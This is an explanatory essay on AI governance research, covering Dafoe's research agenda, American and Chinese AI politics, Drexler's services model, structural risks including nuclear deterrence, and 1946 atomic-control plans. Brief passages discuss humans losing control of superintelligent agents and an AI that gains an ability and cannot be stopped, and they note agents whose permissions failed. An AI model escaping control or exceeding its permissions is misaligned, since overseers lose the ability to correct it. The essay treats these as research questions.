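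Governments may then support "national champions" so that their countries are not shut out. They may also cut taxes on AI firms to stop them from leaving. Dafoe feared a race to the bottom in which countries put the interests of investors first, just when they might need more revenue to support people who had lost their jobs. He asked whether countries could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to prevent this, or whether AI businesses were too tied to their locations to move.

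Publics can upset the plans of all the other actors. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried and failed to persuade people that the launch did not matter much. Within months the United States had changed its technology policy and begun to set up the research agency now called DARPA.

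In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe discussed Vladimir Putin's much-quoted remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made it while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event, and he added that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous. The media mostly reported the first part. This worried Dafoe because an arms race can begin when each side merely thinks the other believes there is one.

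Having many actors makes agreements harder to reach and keep, but it also means that some people can refuse orders. Some authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on citizens, and autonomous weapons could remove that protection. AI might also strengthen citizens. A personal AI adviser could help people follow politics with little effort, or let someone promise to vote for a third party if 40% of other voters did the same. But Dafoe expected advisers this good to come late, perhaps close to the arrival of general AI, while surveillance tools could come soon. Governments could then have years to use AI against their opponents before citizens gained much help from it.

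### Security against autonomy

The third cluster, ideal governance, is about the governance people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe calls it the least developed part of the agenda. Researchers would have to find values that different groups share, design institutions to serve those values, and describe the benefits of cooperation in a way that appeals to nearly everyone. He wanted this work to begin early because people may accept fair rules more readily while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will end up rich.

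Dafoe identified two principles in tension, security and autonomy. Security means protection from unsafe AI and from other dangerous technologies that AI might help people invent. Autonomy covers freedom, national sovereignty and continuity with existing arrangements. Security may require central control over AI development, or close surveillance of every project and the ability to shut it down quickly. He thought a cooperating multipolar world might achieve the same security but was not sure, and wrote that it "may require concentration of power and authority".

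Dafoe does not rule out something like Bostrom's singleton. One of his four models for an international agency would give it a monopoly on the dangerous technology, and he asks whether one leading developer could "stabilise" the world alone without risking catastrophe. Unlike much of the earlier writing, however, he treats central control as a drawback to minimise, and asks for the "least infringing" arrangement that would still be safe.

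Surveillance that reveals very little might ease the tension. Some forms of encryption let a computer search data for signs of a crime while the data remain encrypted, so the searcher need not see the rest. Similar methods might let inspectors check an AI project without learning its secrets. This would protect privacy, but it would not settle who controls the system or decides what it searches for.

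Dafoe points to measures that countries have long used to stop a powerful institution from becoming a tyranny, such as free elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. Courts and constitutions constrain a ruler partly because officials, soldiers and citizens can refuse to obey. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe expects AI to make their cooperation less necessary, which would weaken these safeguards. He warns that advanced AI could make older lessons about government less relevant, but he leaves later researchers to work out what should replace them.

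Dafoe (2019) added policy as a fourth area of work, which meant translating long-term goals into practical steps that governments and companies could take soon. By then his colleagues had begun to collect evidence about two actors in the politics cluster, the American public and the Chinese state.

### What Americans thought of AI in 2018

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). YouGov matched and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population, and Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. After reading a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, 41% of respondents supported developing it, 22% opposed it, and most of the others were neutral.

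Support varied widely by income, education and gender. It was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those with incomes below $30,000. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no more than a high school education. Men were also more supportive than women, at 47% and 35%. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic.

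Eighty-two percent of respondents agreed that AI and robots need careful management, close to the 88% in an earlier European survey. But only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41% for technology companies. On the question of who should develop AI, university researchers came first with 50%, and the US military had 49%. More than four in ten respondents had no confidence at all in Facebook.

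Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether a news story could change people's minds about an arms race with China. One group read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Two other groups read that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these stories quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to a common humanity. Only the Musk story had a clear effect. It reduced support for more military investment in AI, by 27% according to the report's main text, though the summary describes the decrease as slight. The Hawking story contained the same warning about war but changed little, so the result is weak evidence that information about danger makes people more peaceful.

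The experiment also showed that many people did not see a conflict between racing and cooperating. Support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military investment. This could make it easier for a government to promise both, and voters might be less likely to notice when one policy undermines the other.

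Respondents were more worried about advanced AI than about AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than the median person. Some 34% expected these machines to be harmful, including 12% who thought they could be extremely bad and possibly cause human extinction, while 26% expected them to be good. The public also expected them much sooner than specialists did, with a 50% chance of their arrival by 2026. The survey of AI researchers, which used the same method, put that date at 2061, though for a stricter definition. The public's date was too early, but it looks more reasonable now than it did in 2019.

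Even so, people ranked AI low among 15 global risks over the next ten years, well below cyber attacks and extreme weather. They may have expected the harm to come later, but such answers are hard to interpret. For example, people considered AI that might physically harm its users a slightly more important problem than an AI failure that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe suppose that respondents rated the second problem lower because they thought it unlikely.

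Later research has found similar uncertainty. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2025), a report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes mixed views among American adults and attributes them partly to unfamiliarity. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched, Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* found that Americans' knowledge of AI had hardly changed in two years, despite many new applications. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) reviewed surveys from around the world and found more trust in AI in East Asia than elsewhere.

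### Studied or represented?

One can fairly criticise this early work for studying the public more than it represented them. In the agenda's section on public opinion, Dafoe asks what kinds of reaction might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and hopes that research will help policymakers engage with public opinion when something happens, but he does not ask how the public could take part in decisions. Likewise, Zhang and Dafoe describe the gap between experts and the public on AI risk as an opportunity to educate the public, although the experts may have been more mistaken than the public about when advanced AI would arrive.

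In the cluster on ideal governance, Dafoe asks what publics want from AI and treats them and their leaders as the people an international project should answer to. Zhang later argued more directly that the public has a major stake in AI and should have a voice in policy discussions. A survey also gives officials a reason to listen to people who would never write to them.

But a survey gives the public only a limited voice. Researchers choose the questions and explain the technology, and respondents cannot bargain, propose an alternative or hold anyone to account for ignoring them. The survey found that people wanted careful management and did not trust the government to provide it. The natural next step would have been to ask what kind of body they would trust and how much say they wanted in it.

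### Who makes China's AI policy?

Respondents also misjudged the two leading AI powers. Zhang and Dafoe asked each person to rate either American or Chinese AI research. About 46% rated America's as above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. They cited a colleague, Jeffrey Ding, for evidence that people exaggerated China's abilities, and warned that such exaggeration could increase tension between the countries.

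In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used Chinese-language sources to correct four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with a national strategy in July 2017, that the government directs everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed AI ethics and safety.

To compare the two countries, Ding built an index from four things that drive AI progress. For each driver he took a country's share of the world total on one or more measures, and then averaged the four results:

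| Driver | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Industry | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

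On this measure, China had about half of America's potential. Some people in the industry thought that China's lead in data would outweigh everything else. But China would draw level on the index only if data counted about five times as much as each of the other drivers, which were hardware, research and industry. If w is the relative weight of data, China's score of 20w + 48.5 equals America's 5.5w + 124.6 when w ≈ 5.2. (Ding says "over four times".)

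Ding called the index a first attempt and considered the relative sizes of the scores more important than their exact values. Some of the measures are rough. The number of phone users is a poor guide to the quality of data, and China's share of start-up funding jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Using the 2016 figure would lower China's score from 17 to 14. Such warnings often did not reach the public. Dafoe reported that dozens of news outlets had cited the study, and Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) put the ratio in its headline, although it also quoted Ding's view that some talk of China's progress was "overblown".

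Ding's account of who made Chinese policy has held up better than his figures. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national strategy appeared. One official plan had assigned four agencies to advance the industry, but the 2017 strategy put the science ministry in charge of implementation and omitted the others. The implementation office involved 15 bodies when it opened. Private companies led much of the innovation, though the state was increasing its control over them. More than 35 technology firms had set up Communist Party committees, and officials were discussing 1% stakes that would give the government seats on company boards.

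Chinese opinion on safety was just as divided. Ding found little contact with the Western debate. Of the more than 150 people at a prominent 2017 conference on beneficial AI, only one worked at a Chinese institution. But researchers at the tech company Tencent had helped write a book that called for "strong regulations" on AI. At the book's launch, one law scholar described AI as a trend to embrace without too much worry, while another wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems before they arose.

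The main lesson for the agenda is that China is poorly understood as a single actor. In Ding's account, a promise from Beijing would also have to bind competing ministries, cities and companies. But outsiders have more than one possible partner for cooperation on safety.

Ding's index barely measures how quickly ordinary businesses and public services adopt AI. Later work on this question finds an "implementation gap" in China, with slow take-up of earlier information technologies and a shortage of skilled staff. On a broader recent index that includes education, policy and adoption, China scores 59.4 and the United States 68.1. The two indexes use different scales, so the smaller gap cannot be used to measure progress since 2018, but it is more consistent with Amodei's estimate of a short American lead.

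### When will a state take control?

Most basic AI research was open in 2018, but Dafoe thought this might change if governments came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a military or economic asset. He asked at what point a state would try to control AI research, close it to outsiders or "securitise" it (treat it as a matter of national security). He also asked which legal tools a state would use and how companies would respond.

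According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, but the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

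Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had enough evidence to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argued that the department had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required.

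Dafoe was right to expect that a government might apply national-security law to a leading AI company before the arrival of superintelligence. But he grouped control, closure and securitisation in one question, and in this case they did not occur together. The department used its power as a customer to exclude Anthropic from military work, but did not take over the company's research or forbid it to publish. The trigger was also different from those he had listed. The department already regarded AI as useful for defence when it signed the contract, and the conflict began when Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its product.

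That makes the case weak evidence about when a state would seize or close a laboratory, a far more drastic step, but better evidence about companies' bargaining power. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and go to court, but it could not make the department accept the company's. A government that can buy from other developers also has little need to take one over. If only one company had the most powerful system, its refusal would hurt the government much more, and direct control might look more attractive.

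The two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out closely resemble the dangers in the agenda. Dafoe had feared that autonomous weapons would remove the soldier who could refuse an order, and Anthropic was trying to do some of that refusing as a company. It is fair to question whether a supplier should have that power, since voters can't remove its management as they can a government. Yet "all lawful purposes" protects citizens only as far as the law does, and law often lags behind technology. The 2018 survey doesn't clearly support either side. About half of respondents had confidence in the military to develop AI, but surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties was among their greatest concerns.

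Dafoe placed surveillance and repression under domestic politics, a group of questions he thought generally less relevant if general AI came within ten years. Eight years later, these issues were the subject of one of the main legal disputes between an AI company and its own government. Short timelines may make these questions more urgent, because they leave legislators less time to decide which purposes should be lawful.

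## One agent, many systems or a general technology

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, do not require superintelligence. In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe explained why people who worry mainly about human extinction should study such dangers too. He described three perspectives on advanced AI that start from different assumptions and lead researchers to different work.

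### Three perspectives

Dafoe calls the single-project picture, in which one or a few AI agents are vastly more capable than everyone else, the superintelligence perspective. It is most useful if takeoff is fast. The great danger is that people permanently lose control of such an agent. Besides making the agent safe, people have to manage the competition between developers and solve what he calls "constitution design", the problem of how the winner will control its superintelligence and share what it produces. On this view, researchers should concentrate on the groups most likely to build superintelligence and help them get the right expertise, organisation and culture.

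The ecology perspective assumes a large and varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Alone or together with people, they outperform humans at strategically important tasks. One of Dafoe's examples is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine workers multiply until they earn only enough to keep running. They push biological humans out of the economy without any single event in which a superintelligence takes over. Much of the danger is the value erosion that Dafoe described in 2018. Aligning each machine with its owner would not prevent this, so researchers also have to study how the systems interact and what rules could govern them.

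The general purpose technology perspective likens AI to steam power or electricity. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe defined such a technology as one that is a valuable input to many processes and enables important further innovations. On this view, even unremarkable AI could bring the harms that Dafoe had described to sceptics in 2018, such as mass surveillance and a world economy in the hands of a few firms. It could also shift military power between states. The chapter notes that workers and liberal institutions benefited from the past two centuries of technology, arguably because the new economies and armies needed them. Economies and armies that rely on AI may not need them in the same way. Existing institutions will probably help determine the outcome, on this view, so the field needs social scientists and policymakers as well as engineers.

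### A sufficient condition but not a necessary one

Dafoe's central claim is that the superintelligence perspective describes a sufficient condition for existential risk from AI, but not a necessary one. An uncontrolled agent far more capable than humanity would be enough to put humanity's future at risk, but great-power war and robust totalitarianism, two other dangers in his 2018 agenda, could do so without such an agent. Proving that superintelligent agents are impossible would therefore not show that AI is safe.

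AI can also increase existential risk indirectly, through what Dafoe calls risk factors. He compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% in a calm world and 20% in a confrontation between great powers, and that a confrontation has a 30% chance of happening. The total risk is then

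0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

Diplomats who prevented the confrontation would reduce the risk to 5%, without any change to the AI.

Dafoe gave no real probabilities, so his argument shows that other routes to catastrophe exist but not how much attention they deserve. He thought that people concerned with extinction often preferred the superintelligence perspective because it gives the most concrete account of how humans could lose all power. The other routes usually need more steps. For example, humanity could recover even from a terrible war unless something made the damage permanent.

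### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, worked out in detail how a world of many AI systems might reach superhuman ability. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own and suggested looking instead at what AI systems do for their users. He called this alternative comprehensive AI services.

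A service is a task such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. The collection of services can become comprehensive because one of them is developing new services. When a user needs something new, some systems interpret the request and ask questions, some design and test a product, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. Together they could do anything that a single general AI could, although no one system would need every skill.

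Drexler also argued that an intelligence explosion does not require an agent that rewrites itself:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do, such as inventing new training methods, are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore gradually automate AI research, and each improvement will help to produce the next.

The first step is an assumption, and anyone who doubts it can reject the conclusion. But if the assumption holds, Bostrom's feedback loop can run through a whole research industry, where people can inspect and test the intermediate products.

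Drexler's favourite example of a safe superhuman service was translation. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it delivers the text, so it has no reason to acquire money or resist being switched off. Drexler expected optimisation to narrow its focus further, because any ability that doesn't improve the translation wastes computing power. Developers could also test each component separately and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals.

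He concluded that there was little practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, since services could provide the same benefits with less danger. He expected people to let AI make tactical decisions that depend on speed, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves because they would have time to consider them. An AI good enough to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options.

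### Do services turn into agents?

One objection is that people will combine services into agents anyway. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), attributes this worry to Bostrom and the writer Gwern. An AI is more useful when people can hand over more tasks to it, so competing organisations may be unable to resist turning a tool into an agent. The review adds that a set of specialised tools might behave like an agent even if no single tool does.

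The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler's argument about useful services also leaves out the possibility that someone might want a general agent in order to seize power before the rest of the world had prepared its defences.

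Drexler conceded much of this. He wrote that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that people would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented". But he expected superhuman services to come first and to provide security systems that could contain the agents. So he and Bostrom disagreed less about whether dangerous agents were possible than about what the world would be like when they arrived.

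The agents of 2026 support parts of both views. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates an agent as a general-purpose model that plans and reasons, connected to memory, a web browser and other tools. Users often give the agent a goal in ordinary language, and it can pursue that goal with much less human help than earlier systems needed. One popular agent, Manus, can search the web, develop software and make purchases.

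Drexler was right that developers would assemble systems from components, and that AI would speed up AI research before any single machine took over the whole process. He also allowed for agents with limited tasks, and a company that uses an agent to repair one program is still buying a service. But he expected much of the safety to come from narrow abilities, whereas the single model at the centre of a modern agent can translate, write code and plan. That model is limited mostly by its training, instructions and permissions, and these can fail, as they did in the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training in 2026.

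Teams of agents are harder to place in Dafoe's scheme. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes Amodei, who describes superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", where countless models work together and complete weeks-long tasks without supervision. Such a team would contain many systems, but they could all be copies of one model owned by one company. Drexler's safeguards depend on diverse and independent systems, and copies are poor checks on one another because they may share flaws. The company could also gain as much power as the owner of a single superintelligent agent. Drexler thought automated research was compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so his model does not settle who would control the services.

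### Harm without a culprit

Analysts in the late 2010s usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division directs attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

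| Kind of risk | How the harm arises | Example | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses AI unethically | A fake video that disrupts an election | The user, or whoever controls access |
| Accident | A system behaves in an unintended way | A self-driving car misreads the road | A more careful or skilful engineer |
| Structural | Incentives push even well-meaning people towards dangerous choices | Better sensors make nuclear forces feel insecure | Many people or states acting together |

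A risk is structural if better behaviour by one person would make almost no difference to it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Dafoe's 2020 essay gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, climate change, strategic bombers and blitzkrieg (the fast mechanised attacks of the Second World War). The engines worked as intended, and it is hard to blame these results on any one careless engineer or malicious driver. The example fits climate change better than war, because the people who ordered blitzkrieg attacks meant to attack and are still responsible for doing so, even if the engine helps explain why such attacks became possible and tempting.

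Existing pressures can also make AI itself more dangerous. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

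The Uber crash was therefore both an accident and the result of structural pressures, and most real cases probably have similarly mixed causes. The three categories are thus more useful for asking questions about an event than for classifying it. Almost every disaster has some bad incentive behind it, so a purely structural explanation could excuse everyone too easily. Regulators can both hold individuals responsible and change the rules so that companies gain less from cutting corners.

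### How better sensors could make nuclear war more likely

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest case of a structural risk in the article. Nobody has to misuse AI, and every AI system can work perfectly:

1. Two rival states avoid attacking each other because each has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate.
2. One state uses AI to combine satellite images, undersea sensor readings and other data, and becomes much better at finding the other's missiles and submarines.
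3. The other state can no longer be sure that its weapons would survive, even if nobody plans to attack them.
4. In a crisis, it comes under pressure to escalate before it loses the ability to respond.
5. The first state expects this and has a reason to act even sooner.

The war that follows might involve no autonomous weapons at all.

A simplified calculation shows how abruptly the third step could happen. Suppose a state has ten submarines, and its rival has the same independent chance, q, of finding and destroying each one in a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − q¹⁰:

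| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 97% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

Raising the chance of finding each submarine from 50% to 70% hardly matters, while raising it from 90% to 99% removes most of the deterrent. The chances would not be independent in practice, because one breakthrough in sensing might expose the whole fleet. Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief that the sensors had become this good. But states could respond with quieter submarines or more decoys, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was.

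A state that gives up its own sensors is still exposed to its rival's, so neither state can remove the danger alone. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described a similar trap with autonomous weapons. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw some hope in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Such agreements require the parties to define the problem the same way, agree on limits, monitor compliance and punish violations.

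### Leading laboratories or a broad portfolio?

If a fast takeoff is coming soon, much of this work may be a distraction. An AI that improved itself within weeks and gained a decisive strategic advantage would leave courts and treaty negotiators no time to respond. The outcome would then depend on the safety and conduct of the project that built it. Dafoe accepted that the more people expect rapid self-improvement soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on AI safety and the groups at the cutting edge.

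*Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent defence of the fast-takeoff view, predicts a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train. It suggests that such AI might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 30 person-years of research or less, and is pessimistic about attempts to delay or govern it. If this is right, broad institution-building may well come too late. Focusing on today's leading laboratories could also fail, because a small, obscure team might do the decisive work. The narrow strategy requires a fast takeoff that is also predictable enough for people to know which laboratory to influence.

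Dafoe answered that nobody knew which dynamics would matter most, so the field needed a "broad and diverse portfolio". He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis, with close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island. He admitted that breadth made it harder to choose priorities.

A portfolio makes sense when the first few researchers on a neglected problem achieve more than the hundredth on a popular one, or when work on one problem helps with others. Both conditions were plausible in 2020, because the field was small and knowledge of great-power rivalry, for example, was useful from all three perspectives. Uncertainty alone would not justify a portfolio. If every extra researcher did the same amount of good on a given problem, the field should put everyone on the problem with the highest expected benefit.

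Dafoe also estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research came from things other than written answers, such as expertise, credibility, contacts, and the training and placement of junior researchers. These would help when a chief executive, general or head of state had to make an important decision. He expected any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance to fail, but thought that trying to write one was good preparation.

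Dafoe's example was the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such weapons in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempt to establish it in 1945–1946 depended on espionage, Soviet-American bargaining and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have planned for in 1913. Dafoe concluded that the field needed adaptable experts with trusted access to people in power.

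The 80% figure is a rough guess by Dafoe, who led a research centre and had an interest in the conclusion. It is also hard to test, because even a project that answers no question can count as training. Dafoe partly guarded against this by advising most people to focus on producing good research anyway.

### Many people and many machines

Some technical researchers were also moving beyond the case of one person and one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, organised 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved:

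| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or united institution** | Understand, instruct and shut down the system | Keep control as the systems interact |
| **Several people or institutions** | Share control of the system | Prevent harm from the combined behaviour of everyone's systems |

Most earlier safety research dealt with one person and one machine. Critch and Krueger placed 12 of their 29 research directions in that category and the other 17 in more complicated cases. They reasoned that as soon as one person can safely delegate work to a powerful AI, other people will want a share of the control and companies will sell or copy the system, so success in the simplest case would soon lead to many people and many machines.

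Like Dafoe, they thought AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond, and self-copying machines might overwhelm people in a similar way. They also described a disaster with no single responsible team. One group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and another publishes an algorithm that the system finds and uses to gain that ability. Nobody can then stop the resulting AI, which neither group set out to build.

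Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether diplomacy alone could manage such a world. Diplomacy can act quickly, as when states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer. But automated systems can cause harm much faster. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms with competing owners helped make the American stock market plunge suddenly. Critch and Krueger therefore recommended developing technical methods for shared control before anyone urgently needed them. Such methods could let rival states or companies oversee the same AI, if they could first agree on who should share control.

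## International control of AI: one body or many

Rival states could oversee the same AI only through an arrangement they all trusted. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe described how such arrangements usually develop. Countries begin with norms, which are rough understandings about what each side will not tolerate. They then sign weak treaties, often bilateral or regional. Finally, they set up a permanent organisation that can settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it.

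### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe outlined four models for an AI organisation, each more powerful than the last. He described only what each body would do, but readers can infer its likely drawbacks and failures from its powers.

| Body | What it does | What states give up | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Sets and administers safety standards | The freedom to decide for themselves what counts as safe | States ignore the standards, or the technology outruns them |
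| Verification body | Also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions | Some secrecy, and the right to judge their own conduct | Inspectors miss a hidden project, or no state dares to punish the offender |
| Enforcement body | Also stops offenders itself | The ability to defy its rulings | It is too weak to coerce a great power, or strong enough to abuse everyone |
| Development authority | Holds the dangerous technology itself, as a monopoly | The technology | Someone steals the technology, builds a secret rival or takes over the authority |

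Dafoe considered a standards agency feasible and almost certainly worth creating. Rivals need to know what counts as compliance before one can accuse another of breaking the rules.

His examples of a verification body were the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body depends on its members to act on its findings, and they often hesitate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Syria, whose government killed civilians with chemical weapons despite worldwide condemnation and suffered few consequences.

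An enforcement body could act without waiting for its members, but to coerce the United States or China reliably, it would need more power than any international organisation has ever had. A development authority would have to be independent enough of the great powers that none could use it against the others. Dafoe took this model from an American plan for the atomic bomb.

### The atomic plans of 1946

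In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was their physics expert.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine's owners intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the large reactors and separation plants. Any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would be a warning.

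The Authority would also study atomic explosives, so it would be the first to know if a new discovery made some other material dangerous. Countries could run research reactors, and later power stations, on material leased from the Authority. The consultants believed the Authority could "denature" this material to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is technically impossible.

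The plan allowed for a breakdown. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no country would be far ahead if governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and would continue its atomic programme until the Authority existed.

The consultants left out penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal at the United Nations, added them. Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

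Baruch presented his plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. The veto would remain, and any country with atomic bombs, which then meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty's start.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The survey Baruch proposed would have exposed Soviet mineral resources before the United States gave up anything. The Americans could then have withdrawn and kept both the information and their bombs.

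Ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side had shown any willingness to change its position in six months of debate. Both had continued their bomb programmes during that time, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

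Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Even with more willing leaders, the two countries would have faced a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital to his country's survival.

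A single case cannot prove that every such plan will fail, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The episode is also evidence that radical ideas can become official policy. Influential people in the only country with the atomic bomb seriously considered giving it up. But they had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, and there may be no equally clear demonstration of AI's dangers before it is too late.

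Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, many more people have access to it, and outsiders cannot verify its development as easily as they can a nuclear test. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little by building more. AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful, so countries may always be tempted to cheat.

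### How could outsiders check an AI developer?

The trade-off between transparency and security would be less severe if developers could prove that they were following the rules without revealing everything else. Brundage and colleagues looked for ways to do this, mainly for companies, which had published many ethical principles without giving outsiders a way to check whether they followed them. They pointed out that airline passengers rely on a system of laws, norms, institutions and technology to keep flying safe, not on the manufacturer's advertising.

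Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to show that they are probably true or false. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague. A promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a system's risks before publication is much easier to check. Their ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Institutions:** independent audits, "red teams" that look for ways to misuse a system, rewards for people who report flaws, and shared records of accidents.
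- **Software:** logs that let investigators trace a failure, research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and methods for training AI on private data without exposing them.
- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public money for computers so that academics can test companies' claims.

Such checks could ease races between companies. For agreements between states, the most promising item is hardware. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each performs a limited number of operations per second. This gives a ceiling on what a data centre can do:

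maximum operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

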